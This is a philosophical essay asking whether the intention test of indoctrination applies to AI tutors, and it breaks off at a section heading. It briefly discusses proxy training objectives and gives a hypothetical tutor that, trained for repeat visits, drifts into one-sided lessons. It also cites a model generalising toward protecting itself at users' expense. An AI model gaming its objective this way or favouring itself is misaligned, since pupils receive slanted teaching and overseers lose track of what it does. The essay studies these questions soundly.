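# Whether the intention test of indoctrination applies to AI systems

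## What indoctrination means and what an AI tutor is

Indoctrination is teaching that fixes beliefs in people's minds while bypassing their own judgement. Huttunen (2016), in *Habermas and the Problem of Indoctrination*, defines it as "unethical influencing in a teaching situation", which doesn't specify which influences are unethical. Philosophers of education have argued over that question since the 1960s. One well-known answer is the philosopher Ivan Snook's intention test, under which teaching is indoctrination if and only if the teacher intends pupils to hold a belief regardless of the evidence.

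The philosophers who first debated the intention test had human teachers in mind. Pupils now also learn from AI tutors, software that explains, questions and corrects in conversation. It is unclear whether such software intends anything, but it may still leave a pupil with an unshakeable belief, one that contrary evidence or argument would not change. Whether that is indoctrination depends partly on what the word means and partly on how the software comes to teach what it teaches.

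### A word of blame

"Indoctrination" was once a neutral word. Lang (2007), in *The Great Indoctrination Re-construction Project*, cites a 1901 dictionary that defined it as "instruction, formal teaching", and for a decade or two afterwards educators used it interchangeably with "education". In 1909 one of them described the schooling of immigrants' children as implanting an Anglo-Saxon conception of righteousness, law and order. The word became negative through John Dewey and the Progressive education movement, who wanted pupils to reach conclusions through their own inquiry and objected to schools that bred docility. The Progressives associated the word with totalitarian states and religious schooling, and it kept that association. W. I. McGucken, a Catholic educator, still defended indoctrination in 1937, arguing that schools indoctrinate children with the multiplication table and nobody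 complains, so Catholic schools need not apologise for doing the same with ideas about God. By 1964 the philosopher John Wilson took it for granted that indoctrination was pernicious and asked only where its boundary lay.

Lang concludes from this history that philosophers constructed the concept of indoctrination to protect a liberal ideal, the individual who decides rationally and independently what to believe, rather than discovering what indoctrination is. In Lang's view, they were drawn to intention partly because liberal moral thinkers expect a wrong act to have an agent who meant something by it. If so, the intention requirement may owe more to a particular moral outlook than to the harm pupils suffer. This suspicion is more pressing when the teacher is a machine. But a concept's history does not refute it, and the Progressives may have noticed a real wrong for parochial reasons.

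The blame the word carries also makes it useful in politics. Pavel (2026), in *The Limits of "Indoctrination" Talk*, on the APA Blog, describes how these disputes usually go. Someone calls a book or topic indoctrination, its defenders deny the charge, neither side trusts the other, and whoever has the power to decide does so. In Idaho, a teacher received a reprimand for a classroom sign that read "Everyone is welcome here" above drawings of hands in various skin tones. Pavel doubts that any definition could settle such disputes, because children acquire a language, loyalties and habits of reasoning through processes they cannot examine rationally, and every definition will count some of these processes as indoctrination. This objection is strong against attempts to police flags and reading lists, but much weaker when someone sets out to put a belief beyond question. A definition that handled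 only those cases would still be worth having.

### Four features of teaching

Most definitions of indoctrination rely on one or more of four features of teaching: its content, its method, the teacher's aim, and the result.

The first test of indoctrination in the modern debate concerns what is taught. In the version Ranalli sets out in *Indoctrination*, teaching becomes indoctrination when its subject matter is an ideology, a worldview made of connected values and rigid beliefs. One problem with this test is that it also counts civics lessons that praise democracy. R. M. Hare, a British moral philosopher, objected that the approach presupposes a right doctrine and a teacher who knows which it is. Thomas Green, writing in the same period, thought a teacher could indoctrinate pupils with true beliefs, which the pupils would hold without knowing they were true.

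Others define indoctrination by its method. A class that penalizes pupils for questioning God's existence seems to coerce belief, because they have no chance to weigh the reasons. But a skilled indoctrinator may supply plenty of reasons and rehearsed answers to every likely objection. Small children also have to accept some principles of reasoning before they can evaluate anything.

Snook made intention the decisive feature of indoctrination, and philosophers disagree about it more than about the other features. Casement (1983), in *Another Look At Indoctrination*, denied that intention was necessary and complained that the whole debate had overlooked the learner's experience. Ranalli's survey sorts theories by content, method and outcome, with no separate heading for intention.

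The fourth feature is outcome. On the outcome test, teaching is indoctrination when it leaves pupils with unshakeable beliefs, whatever the teacher intended. Ranalli raises a difficult case for the view that indoctrination is always bad. Pupils who learn that the Earth is round and dismiss flat-earth theories without considering them seem no worse off. The related system-based account attributes the outcome to a whole arrangement of authorities and institutions, not only to one teacher. Pavel finds this account the most promising but still inadequate.

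Judging the same lesson by each of the four features can lead to different conclusions. A teacher has eight-year-olds chant the seven times table every morning until they cannot get it wrong. The teacher gives no reasons, but would be delighted if a child checked seven times eight with counters. By the end of term, nobody could talk the pupils out of the answer. The lesson is not indoctrination if judged by its content, since arithmetic is no ideology, or by the teacher's intention. It is indoctrination if judged by its method, because chanting gives the children no means of assessing what they chant, or by its outcome, taken strictly. Hare used multiplication tables to argue that method alone cannot be the mark of indoctrination. If the children instead chanted that their country has never fought an unjust war, and the teacher still welcomed doubters, only the judgment based on content would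 change. Yet many people will find this second lesson far more troubling.

### How an AI tutor comes to behave as it does

Students already commonly use AI to learn. According to the OECD's *PISA 2025 Results*, 46% of 15-year-old students in OECD countries use AI chatbots at least weekly to help them learn. That figure includes general chatbots such as ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence of how many students use products built for teaching. A RAND survey, reported in MeriTalk SLG's *AI Use for Homework Jumps, Schools Urged to Clarify Rules* (2026), found that 62% of students from middle school to college used AI for homework in December 2025, up from 48% that May.

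A typical AI tutor runs on a large language model, a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Different people shape its behaviour at different stages.

The first stage is training on text. Delikoura, Fung and Hui (2025), in *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning*, describe this text as an enormous collection of textbooks, essays, online forums and academic websites. The training procedure has the model predict the next token of a passage, compares the prediction with the actual next token, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that token more likely next time. After a vast number of adjustments, the model continues a text much as its sources would. If most of the sources tell a story one way, the model's most likely continuation tells it that way too, although no programmer wrote the story in. Developers filter the collection, but Delikoura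 and colleagues note that its size makes a full audit very hard. They cite research in which models gave more confident or positive assessments in response to prompts with male-associated names than to the same prompts with female-associated names.

Next, the model writes answers, which are scored by human raters, by a second program, or from a record of what users did afterwards. Further training then makes answers like the high-scoring ones more frequent. The score that training adjusts the model to increase is called the training objective. It is a proxy for what the organisation wants, so a model can score well without doing what the organisation wants. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out the values that the company Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, and they concede that the models' behaviour might not always match. They add that training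 even a narrow habit often has broad effects. For example, a model that learns always to recommend professional help, even when this does the person no good, might generalise towards protecting itself at the expense of the people it talks to.

Standing instructions, which engineers call a system prompt, require no training. The company behind the product places this text before each conversation, usually out of the pupil's sight, and the model's replies depend on it as well as on the pupil's words. Most such instructions are mundane, like the line Lawfare quotes from one Claude model's prompt, which tells it to leave out bullet points and bold type when a user asks. But a system prompt can control what the model teaches as easily as how it formats a page, and the company can rewrite it quickly. Anthropic publishes its prompts, while other laboratories keep theirs private. Delikoura and colleagues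 report that even assigning a model the role of a teacher can shift its tone and reasoning, and may make it more authoritative.

Finally, the school chooses settings such as the year group, the syllabus, the subjects on offer, and whether the tutor gives full answers or only hints.

Suppose a pupil asks an AI tutor why an empire collapsed. The usual explanations come from the tutor's training text. Further training has made a certain style of answer more likely, perhaps one that is brief, friendly and confident. The tutor's standing instructions may limit the reply to the approved syllabus, and its settings adjust it for a twelve-year-old. The pupil reads a single paragraph and can't tell from it which of these stages added a given claim or left another out.

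### Developer, deployer and operator

Three parties divide the work of making and providing an AI tutor. The developer is the organisation that trains the AI model. The deployer is the company that turns the model into a tutoring product and writes its standing instructions. The operator is the school, ministry or parent that gives the product to pupils and chooses its settings.

One body may fill more than one of these roles. Singapore's education ministry builds its own AI tools, which makes it both deployer and operator. Tushara's *All primary, secondary and JC teachers to complete compulsory AI modules* (2026) reports that pupils start using these tools under supervision in the fourth year of primary school. Other governments bring in companies. Computer Weekly's *Six companies selected as AI tutoring development partners* (2026) reports that six British firms were selected as part of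 the UK government's plan to introduce AI tutoring tools in schools. A state can also be an operator. Mauritius has budgeted 25 million rupees for a national learning platform, and Defi Media's *Plateforme nationale d'apprentissage* describes an AI tutor adapted to the country's school syllabus.

Laws and companies give these words other meanings. Askell and colleagues use "operators" for those who build products on Anthropic's platform, whom this report calls deployers. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) uses "developers" for the customers who build on the company's models, but in this report they are also deployers, and OpenAI is the developer. Under the European Union's AI Act, a deployer is whoever uses an AI system under its own authority, which fits the school. "The operator's responsibility" can therefore refer to different parties in different documents.

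### Three invented tutors

Tutor A teaches history in every state school of an imaginary country. The education ministry wants pupils to regard the official account of the nation's founding as unquestionable, and says so in its contract with the company that supplies the tutor. The company therefore writes standing instructions for the tutor to present the official account as settled, respond to doubts with reassurance, and leave out rival accounts. The ministry is the operator and the supplier is the deployer. The developer sells the same model to thousands of customers and doesn't know what the ministry asked for.

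No one gives Tutor B any instruction about what pupils should believe. The developer trains the model only to increase the rate at which pupils come back within the week. Pupils return more often after a lesson with heroes and villains than after one that makes a good case for each side, so training makes the first sort of lesson more common. After some months, the tutor's lessons on nuclear power contain only the case against it. No one at the developer, the deployer or the school wanted this, though whether any of them should have expected it is a separate question.

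Tutor C's training objective rewards clear and accurate answers. Its standing instructions are bland, and the school left its settings unchanged. Most of its training text about one colonial famine attributes the famine to drought alone, while a smaller body of historical work attributes it to the colonial government's grain policy. Tutor C tells its pupils that drought caused the famine. The raters who scored the model's answers never came across the topic, and nobody at any stage noticed the slant.

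To keep the comparison fair, we can suppose that each tutor has the same kind of result. After a year, many of its pupils have an unshakeable belief in the official founding story, the case against nuclear power, or the drought, depending on the tutor, and they dismiss good evidence against it when they later encounter it.

OpenAI has made commitments that bear on the first two cases. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, it promises never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT, which would rule out a Tutor A among them. It also says it intends to optimise answers for users' benefit and not for revenue, which is hard to reconcile with a tutor whose training rewards repeat custom. Both commitments concern what the company means to do, so Tutor C's slant would break neither.

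It is unclear which of the three tutors indoctrinates, and who does the indoctrinating. Even Tutor A, the plainest case, is difficult. The ministry has the aim, but it reaches pupils only through the software, which may have no aims at all.

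## How the intention test works and what it requires

J. P. White and Ivan Snook gave the intention test its best-known forms. It is easier to see what the test requires of a teacher's mind by considering a human teacher first, and then asking whether software could meet the same requirements.

### Two definitions

In 1967 White, a British philosopher of education, defined indoctrinating people as trying to get them to believe a proposition "in such a way that nothing will shake that belief". He came to the subject through a doubt about his own work. He had taught liberal studies to technical-college students, and Lang (1971), in *The Concept of Indoctrination*, quotes him wondering whether his choice of topics was drawing them towards his politics, however carefully he kept to the facts. Under his definition, this would be indoctrination only if he had been trying to make their beliefs unshakeable.

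White argued that indoctrinating is an activity, and that activities differ in what the person doing them is trying to achieve. He thought that if indoctrination required no particular aim, any belief a pupil picked up from anything a teacher did would count as indoctrination, and the word would become useless. But people can do things without trying to, such as waking the neighbours or boring their guests. The word would also still have limits without the aim, since one could reserve it for teaching that produces unshakeable beliefs, as outcome tests do.

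Snook developed his version in a 1968 doctoral thesis at the University of Illinois and published it in *The concept of indoctrination* (1970). He wrote that a person indoctrinates by teaching "with the intention that the pupil or pupils believe P regardless of the evidence", where P is a proposition or a set of propositions. He offered this as a necessary and sufficient condition. He also edited *Concepts of indoctrination* (1972), which includes White's work and an essay by Snook connecting indoctrination with moral responsibility.

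The two wordings classify some cases differently. Suppose a geometry teacher wants pupils to follow the proof of Pythagoras's theorem and become so sure of the theorem that nothing will shake them. This is indoctrination under White's wording, taken literally, but not under Snook's, because the teacher wants the certainty to rest on the proof. Snook complained that White's condition would also count a teacher of the multiplication tables as an indoctrinator. White accepted that someone could indoctrinate pupils even in the tables, though he found it hard to see why anyone would want to.

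Neither definition limits indoctrination to particular subjects. White imagined a teacher who convinces a boy that Melbourne is the capital of Australia and discourages him from looking at atlases. I. M. M. Gregory and R. G. Woods, who thought that only doctrines could be indoctrinated, replied that this was more like a practical joke or a confidence trick. But the detail about the atlases supports White, because a practical joker wants the boy to find out eventually, and this teacher tries to prevent that.

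Snook checked his definition against a list of cases. He thought some were plainly indoctrination, such as teaching an ideology as the only rational one, or teaching as certain what the teacher knows to be uncertain. He thought that training small children to behave, teaching facts by rote, and unconsciously influencing a child in some direction only looked like indoctrination, and he excluded them because teachers cannot avoid them. Lang asks why that should matter, and whether avoidability has become an unstated condition. Lopez (2013), in *The Nature of Indoctrination and Its Role in a Proper Education*, objects that Snook has built a moral judgment into the concept, when one ought to find out what indoctrination is before deciding whether it is bad. If Lopez is right, the fit between Snook's definition and his list is weak evidence for the definition, because the same moral assumption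 shaped both. Critics of the test would want to argue about unconscious influence in particular, which Snook's list already excludes.

The test does not require teachers to see themselves as indoctrinators. A zealous teacher who says "I am giving these children firm foundations" still meets it if she intends the children's beliefs to survive any evidence against them.

### Belief, fixed belief and further aims

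Nearly every teacher intends pupils to believe things. A chemistry teacher, for example, wants the class to believe that water consists of hydrogen and oxygen. That intention does not meet the test, which requires the teacher to intend that pupils hold a belief nothing will shake. White distinguished both from two other intentions: that pupils can recite a form of words, and that they believe something only if they have seen good grounds for it. He suspected that much of the disagreement about indoctrination arose because writers had different intentions in mind. For instance, someone who says that all early moral education is indoctrination is probably counting every attempt to make a child believe something.

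One way to tell whether a teacher aims to persuade or to fix a belief is to consider how the teacher would react if a pupil later changed their mind for good reasons. Hare wrote, half-jokingly, that when a former pupil grows up and disagrees with everything the teacher ever said, an educator will be pleased and an indoctrinator will not.

Hare's remark also raises a question of timing that Snook's definition leaves open. A parent may tell a four-year-old that hitting is wrong and refuse to discuss it, but look forward to discussing it in ten years. For Hare this is not indoctrination, because the parent's ultimate aim is a child who thinks independently. Lopez observes that it can look like a straightforward case of indoctrination on Snook's account, which does not mention ultimate aims. Lopez adds that if the parent never has the later discussion, the fault probably lies in that failure,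 not in how the parent taught the four-year-old. This seems right about blame, but it means someone could end up with an unshakeable belief through a plan that was innocent throughout but never finished.

Some teachers want pupils to hold a fixed belief only as a means to something else. In a 1970 reply to Gregory and Woods, White described a teacher in a working-class district who wants a docile workforce, for the good of the economy and political stability. To get pupils to believe they are fit only for manual work, the teacher takes them round factories and bus garages, and brings in policemen, clergymen and magistrates to strengthen their respect for authority. Casement has a similar example, in which a teacher gets pupils to accept claims of racial inferiority uncritically, knowing the claims are false, in order to keep the controlling race in power. Both teachers meet the test because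 they intend the belief to be fixed, and their plans would fail if the pupils began to weigh the evidence.

A teacher can also produce fixed belief as a by-product of another aim. For example, a history teacher who cares only about examination marks might drill one explanation of the First World War for two years because the examiners reward it, and leave the pupils unable to take any other explanation seriously. The teacher would have been just as satisfied if the pupils had kept open minds and earned the same marks. This teacher was not trying to produce unshakeable belief, so White's definition does not apply. Whether Snook's does depends on what he means by intention.

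### The argument from lying and murder

Snook first argues against the rival tests. He thinks that nobody has managed to say which teaching methods are non-rational or what makes subject matter a doctrine, and that people can teach doctrines without indoctrinating. His positive argument, which Peterson reconstructs in detail in *Indoctrination in education* (2008), starts from other words that express moral criticism.

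Snook groups "indoctrinating" with murdering, lying, stealing, wasting time and being unfaithful. We blame people for doing these things, and whether they have done them depends on what they intended. A boy who tells a caller that his mother is out when she is upstairs is lying if he knows she is there, but mistaken if he believes she has gone shopping. Someone who kills without meaning to has not committed murder. Snook concludes that indoctrination must also be intentional, because it harms pupils and we want to hold the indoctrinator responsible for that harm.

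Snook's examples do not all support him. People often waste time without meaning to, and their colleagues reproach them for it anyway. The law punishes manslaughter as well as murder. The examples show that murdering and lying require intent by definition, but not that blame in general requires it. An opponent can accept his point about murder and reply that indoctrinating is more like killing, which people may do deliberately, carelessly or through no fault of their own.

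Snook then argues that the attempt matters more than the success. We blame someone who tries to murder and fails, and he thinks we should likewise blame a teacher who tries to close pupils' minds and fails. Two later philosophers of education, Michael Hand and Harvey Siegel, agree that a kind of teaching that would be indoctrination if it succeeded is objectionable even when it fails. But Hand uses the word "indoctrination" only for the successful cases, as do Robin Barrow and Ronald Woods. Casement makes the same point about lessons on the sinfulness of premarital sex, which pupils in many classrooms have ignored. Burtt (2007), in *Intention Is Not Enough*, imagines a would-be indoctrinator so incompetent that the pupils see through the plan.

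The words in Snook's family differ on whether the act must succeed. A lie is still a lie if nobody believes it, but an attempt to kill is murder only if someone dies. Peterson agrees with Snook that the attempt is enough for indoctrination, because the harm is serious enough that even the attempt deserves censure. That is a good reason to censure the attempt, but not to call it indoctrination, just as courts can punish attempted murder severely without calling it murder. The choice affects how early someone can be accused of indoctrination. If the attempt is enough, a teacher who sets out to put a nation's founding story beyond question is indoctrinating in the first lesson, before any pupil believes the story.

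Lopez supports aim-based accounts with two examples that do not depend on Snook's list of words. In one, a falling stone hits someone on the head and leaves them with a belief they will not examine. They may seem indoctrinated until we learn about the stone, but then we withdraw the word because nobody did this to them. In the other, a medieval scholar believes on the best available evidence that the Earth is the centre of the universe. He teaches this to his students as fact, has no interest in its religious significance, and hopes they will come to share his attitude to inquiry. Some may still become zealots. Lopez thinks the scholar is not indoctrinating, and that his aims explain why.

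The stone example shows only that indoctrination needs someone to do it. Snook claims that the person must also intend it, but someone can do a thing through carelessness. The scholar is a better example for Snook, because he is a teacher who seems innocent even though his lessons may produce unshakeable belief. But he has followed the evidence he had and hopes his students will do the same, so he could seem innocent because he was careful rather than because he meant well.

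### Desired, foreseen and foreseeable outcomes

Snook uses "intend" more broadly than people do in everyday speech, where it roughly means trying to bring something about. On his account, a teacher intends pupils to hold a belief regardless of the evidence if the teacher either desires that outcome or foresees that the teaching will produce it. A merely foreseeable outcome, one the teacher did not expect but should have, does not count as intended.

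Snook defends the inclusion of foreseen outcomes with a legal example. A prisoner blows up a wall to escape, knowing that the explosion will kill a guard. The prisoner does not want the guard to die, but the law will treat the death as murder, and murder requires intent. Snook infers that the law counts the foreseen death as intended. Peterson points out that the example does not prove this, because someone who causes a death while committing a felony, such as blowing up a prison wall, can be charged with murder whether or not they foresaw the death.

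Snook also considers an apparent counterexample. A man types on an IBM typewriter, knowing that this will slightly increase IBM's profits. Snook agrees that it would be odd to say the man intends to increase them, but thinks the oddness disappears when the result matters morally. If a pacifist buys a firm's products because they are cheap and convenient, knowing that the firm also makes weapons, we hold her partly responsible for the weapons.

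We may well hold the pacifist responsible for the weapons, but that does not mean she intends them. A dentist knows that an injection will hurt and is responsible for giving it, but nobody thinks the dentist is trying to cause pain. Similarly, it is more natural to say that the pacifist foresaw the weapons but did not intend them. If Snook lets the moral importance of a result decide whether someone intended it, he can no longer use intention to explain why we blame them. His two-part definition is better understood as the claim that teachers are responsible for closed minds they wanted or expected.

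Understood this way, Snook's test still covers more cases than White's, because people do not try to bring about side effects they merely expect. On Snook's account, the history teacher who drills for the examination is indoctrinating once the teacher realises what the drill is doing to the class. The test may also cover more than Snook would like. A teacher whose class chants the seven times table would probably predict the result. Snook listed rote facts among the things that are not indoctrination, but if foresight is enough, they belong on that list only because they are unavoidable.

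If the three invented tutors were human teachers, the first would meet the test on either definition, because that teacher wants the founding story put beyond question. The second drifts into one-sided lessons on nuclear power because those lessons fill the classroom. This teacher does not want to close anyone's mind, so White's definition does not apply, and Snook's applies only if the teacher has noticed the effect. The third blames the famine on drought in good faith and does not want or expect the pupils to become immune to evidence, so neither definition applies.

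Snook excludes foreseeable outcomes because he thinks that including them would make teaching impossible. In any class, some pupils will predictably accept what they hear and never reconsider it, so every teacher would count as an indoctrinator. Peterson replies that if somebody told the teachers this, they would then foresee the outcome, and Snook's own definition would make them all indoctrinators. Snook can avoid this by requiring that the closed minds result from the teaching, and not from a pupil's religion or wish to fit in with friends. His definition does contain that condition, but Peterson notices that he drops it when he discusses foreseeable outcomes. With the condition restored, Snook's reason for excluding them largely disappears.

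### Can anyone know what a teacher intends?

Tasos Kazepides argued in 1987 that a definition of indoctrination should help people stop it, and that the intention test does not. A school board can change the syllabus, but "no policy maker can control the intentions of teachers", he wrote. Parents who object to their children's lessons would have no remedy except to get the subject removed. Peterson answers that one person can influence another's intentions without controlling them. A head teacher can talk to a teacher about what a course is for, point out where it is leading, and ask for a change.

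That assumes the head teacher can tell what the intentions are. Snook thinks this is often possible, because the accused is rarely the best witness. People who have lied say they made an excuse, and people who have been unfaithful say they had a fling. An observer can infer the aim from the methods and content, though Snook insists that these are only evidence of indoctrination and not part of its definition. White suggests watching what happens when a pupil questions something fundamental. An indoctrinator will put the pupil off with a bad argument or use non-rational persuasion, even while claiming to want pupils to think independently.

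This works well enough for hypocrites, but sincere believers are harder to classify. Burtt describes a teacher so convinced of a religious view that she thinks any possible evidence would support it. She gives her pupils reasons and has no thought of making them believe regardless of the evidence, because she doesn't think there could be any against her view. But she chooses what they read and how questions are framed, they trust her, and they end up closed to evidence that an outsider would find troubling. Snook wanted his definition to cover teachers who inculcate disputed doctrines that they themselves consider certain. To include this teacher, he would have to say that her methods reveal an intention she would sincerely deny having, but then the judgment would rest on her methods and the intention would add little.

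White replied differently to Gregory and Woods's argument that teachers can indoctrinate unknowingly. He called such teachers "unwitting tools in the real indoctrinator's hands". The real indoctrinator may be whoever arranged the curriculum, in which each lesson looks harmless and the purpose becomes clear only when the lessons are seen together. This is plausible when such a person exists, as one does behind Tutor A. But Burtt's believer may have designed her own course. If so, White must either say that she is not indoctrinating or attribute the indoctrination to someone else who does not exist.

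Snook also had a more modest defence, which separates the question of what indoctrination is from the question of whether a particular person has done it. Lang found this rather empty, and Peterson, who had faced accusations of indoctrination every year as a high school peace studies teacher, wanted a definition that teachers could use to answer them. Snook is right that the two questions are separate. Perjury requires intent, even though it is hard to prove. Rival tests also have problems of proof. Burtt notes that working out how pupils hold their beliefs takes the same sort of educated guess about other minds as working out what their teacher intended.

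### Harm that nobody meant

Kazepides's second objection was that the test ignores unintended effects. People insult, embarrass, infuriate and intimidate one another without meaning to. If only intention matters, he argued, a teacher who closes pupils' minds by accident has done nothing we can object to. Snook accepted this conclusion. He said we should not hold teachers morally responsible for what they did not intend, any more than we should call an honest mistake a lie.

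Peterson agrees with him about insults and embarrassment because she thinks blame would be too harsh when the harm is small. But this reason does not apply to indoctrination, since she and Snook both consider its harm serious enough to condemn even failed attempts. Kazepides's verbs also suggest a possibility that Snook overlooks. When someone embarrasses a friend by accident, we still say that they embarrassed the friend, and they still apologise, even though they deserve little or no blame. "Indoctrinate" could work in the same way, so that the teacher's intention affects how much blame is due but not whether indoctrination took place.

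In 1975, Walter Feinberg gave the example of two teachers who use essentially the same methods to teach the same content, get essentially the same results, and differ only in their aims. According to the intention test, one of them indoctrinates and the other does not, which Feinberg found unreasonable. Peterson thinks this is the fundamental problem with the test.

On Snook's view, as Peterson presents it, we should tell the well-meaning teacher what her lessons are doing. If she changes them, all is well. If she carries on, we may conclude that she intends the result after all. This is a sensible way to deal with her future teaching, but it does nothing for the pupils she has already taught, who are in the same condition as those in the next room. Snook could make a bolder reply. If two people deceive the same listener with the same false sentence, and only one of them knew it was false,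 only that one lied. Feinberg's example is persuasive to people who think of indoctrination as an injury, since both classes have suffered equally, but people who think of it as a kind of wrongdoing would expect the teachers to differ. The example does not show which of the two "indoctrination" should mean.

### What a teacher ought to foresee

Peterson tries to meet these objections by widening the intention test. On her definition, teachers intend any result of their actions that they desire, foresee, or ought to have foreseen. In her main example, someone cleans their loaded gun in a crowded café, and it goes off and hits another person. The owner neither wanted nor expected this, but we hold the owner responsible because anyone should have seen that it might happen.

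Peterson's classroom example is a teacher who insists to seven-year-olds that Betsy Ross sewed the first American flag. The teacher may have no view on how the children should hold this belief, and may be teaching it only because it is in the curriculum. Peterson still considers this indoctrination, because young children believe what their teachers tell them and a teacher ought to know that. To avoid it, the teacher should explain that such stories are not always true or, with older pupils, have them examine the evidence. A teacher who takes all reasonable steps like these has not indoctrinated the pupils, even if some still end up with closed minds.

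The definition is practical because an observer can judge what someone ought to have foreseen without guessing at their private thoughts. Under this definition, Feinberg's two teachers receive the same verdict if the effect of their lessons was foreseeable, and sincerity alone no longer clears Burtt's believer of indoctrination.

Peterson's test is a negligence test, and it is doubtful whether it is still an intention test. Peterson relies on a New Hampshire statute that lists four states of mind that can make a person criminally liable: acting purposely, knowingly, recklessly or negligently. People act negligently when they fail to notice a substantial risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. Peterson says that the statute's general term, "culpable mental state", is akin to intent. But the statute treats negligence as separate from purpose and knowledge because the negligent person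 had neither. The owner of the gun in the café did not intend to shoot anyone, and saying otherwise would erase the difference between that case and murder.

This change removes the main argument for requiring intention. Peterson, like Snook, holds that we cannot blame people for indoctrination unless it was intentional. But if the gun's owner deserves blame, people can deserve blame for what they did not intend, and the need to assign blame is no longer a reason to define indoctrination by intention. The comparison with lying and murder also fails, since nobody can lie or murder by negligence. The attempt can no longer take priority over the success either, because nobody can attempt something by negligence. Peterson must either wait to see whether the pupils' minds have closed or condemn the teacher for taking the risk. He seems to do the latter with Betsy Ross, as his verdict rests on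 how seven-year-olds are likely to respond, not on what any of them came to believe.

A negligence test also needs a standard of care, and Peterson's is demanding. Primary-school teachers routinely state facts without qualification, and her reasoning about Betsy Ross would apply to most of those facts. Unless teachers actually add the cautions she describes, her test faces Snook's worry that all teaching would become indoctrination. One could relax the standard by requiring caution only where a claim is disputed or a lot depends on it, but the definition would then depend on subject matter again.

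Her test changes the verdict on two of the three human teachers. The one who drifted into teaching a single side of the nuclear debate should have realised what a year of such lessons would do, and so is indoctrinating even if the thought never occurred to them. The one who teaches that drought caused the famine is harder to judge. If this teacher could not reasonably have known that historians disagree, the slant itself was not their fault. But Peterson's complaint about Betsy Ross is that the teacher presents the story as certain to children who will take it that way, whether or not the teacher knows it is doubtful. The same complaint applies to the third teacher if they presented the drought explanation like this.

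Peterson's negligence test no longer requires teachers to have any particular thought about how their pupils will hold a belief, but it still requires someone who could have foreseen the result and had a duty to guard against it. In the café example, that was the gun's owner, not the gun. Peterson thinks a school, as well as an individual teacher, might meet these conditions.

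## Whether an AI tutor can have the required intention

A gun has no aims, so the blame falls on its owner. An AI tutor is a harder case because it answers objections, tries another approach when a pupil is confused, and can keep to a plan over several lessons. If an AI tutor can intend pupils to hold a belief regardless of the evidence, the intention test applies to the tutor itself. Tutor B might then be indoctrinating its pupils about nuclear power even though no person wanted it to. If an AI tutor can't have that intention, the test applies only to the people who built, sold or chose it.

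People who disagree about machine intention are often asking different questions. Some ask whether a system can mean what it says, or whether anyone could hold it to account. Snook's test depends on a narrower question, whether the system's behaviour is aimed at closing pupils' minds.

### Meaning something and aiming at something

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that language models lack the intentions they would need even to mean what they seem to say. In their example, Sita says that a bat is stuck in the window. She believes it is an animal, but everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Most people would call her statement false, so her intention has determined what she said, even though her listeners would naturally understand her words differently. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that all words get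 their meaning from conventions, which vary between communities, and that the speaker's intention determines which conventions apply. A Canadian's "boot" is footwear, while a British speaker's may be part of a car. They argue that because models learn from text alone, models have no information about the things words refer to and so cannot intend to refer to them.

On this view, Tutor C produced words that its pupils read as saying that drought caused the famine, but it never told them so. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can gain true beliefs and even knowledge from such words, so pupils can presumably gain unshakeable beliefs from them too.

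Both steps of the argument are open to doubt. Lin (2026) points out in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that developers no longer train models only on text. And on some theories, words can be about the world without anybody intending it. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) describe one such theory in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, which Grindrod has applied to language models. On this theory, a word is about something if it does its job by matching some state of the world. They add that the theory does not address whether the model does the matching intentionally. The tutor's sentences would therefore have meaning on this theory, but that would not show that the tutor has an aim.

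Even if Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right about meaning, a system could aim at something without meaning anything. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, mentions New Caledonian crows, which make hooks out of sticks to pull grubs from trees and can make them out of wire in a laboratory. The crow means nothing by its hook, but it is trying to get food. The argument about meaning still matters to Snook's definition, which concerns belief in a proposition, because a system that cannot refer to the famine cannot intend pupils to believe anything about it. At most, it could aim to put pupils into whatever condition makes them return the next week.

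Philosophers also disagree about whether models intend to communicate. According to Freire and colleagues, Montemayor argued that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, did not, because it had no goals or motivations and could not take part in an activity with a shared purpose. Attah replied that models may have communicative intentions in a weak sense, since each output is one choice among many. Freire and colleagues doubt that a large range of possible outputs is enough. Their doubt seems justified, because a shuffled pack of cards also has a vast number of possible orders but has no intentions.

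Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, offers a sceptical argument that better models would not weaken. Fenoglio holds that making a commitment means occupying a position in a social practice, in which others can challenge what one says and impose sanctions. No behaviour can show that a system occupies that position, because the position is not an ability, though Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could grant it. If this is right, it would make no sense to blame Tutor B. The argument therefore bears on responsibility, which was Snook's reason for requiring an intention. It does not bear on whether a system can have an aim, since a toddler who hides her brother's toy has no such position either, and she plainly intends him not to find it.

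### Intention as a functional role

A tutor's fluency is poor evidence that it has an aim, because people readily see intentions where there are none. In an experiment by Heider and Simmel, which Freire and colleagues describe, people who watched simple shapes move about a screen saw pursuit, conflict and escape. In the 1960s, users of the simple chatbot ELIZA credited it with understanding and empathy. According to *AI and World Models* (2026), this instinct misleads people about language models, which contain no beliefs or feelings. The same work suggests that developers have specifically tuned most models to deny being conscious. If so, these denials are no better as evidence than claims of consciousness would be. A pupil who asks a tutor "Are you trying to convince me?" will learn little from the answer. Snook thought that human indoctrinators were also poor witnesses to their own intentions,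 but at least no company has trained a human teacher to deny them.

Lin thinks people should use words such as "belief", "desire" and "intention" only for carefully specified functional roles, meaning what a state does inside a system, whatever the system is made of. Lin rejects both the slogan that language models are just autocomplete and the idea that they are minds. Lin does not think present models have unified beliefs or intentions, but the proposal makes it possible to say what would count as having them.

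The philosopher Michael Bratman described intention as a commitment to a plan that rules out incompatible plans, and Ashton reports that writers on AI crime have adopted his account. Someone in London may want to be in both Los Angeles and Shenzhen tomorrow, but cannot intend to fly to both. Suppose that an AI tutor's stored notes on a pupil included the line "keep away from the grain-policy explanation", and that the software consulted this line before each lesson, chose readings to suit it and dropped lessons that conflicted with it. The note would then play much of the role that an intention plays in a person, whereas a single slanted answer about the famine would not.

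Lin also recommends judging the whole product, because the model's internal numbers stay fixed during use. A tutor that retains nothing between conversations cannot carry a plan for a particular pupil from one to the next. It could still have a tendency to do the same thing in every lesson, which is all Tutor B seems to have. Whether such a tendency can count as an intention depends on what it is a tendency towards.

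### The intentional stance

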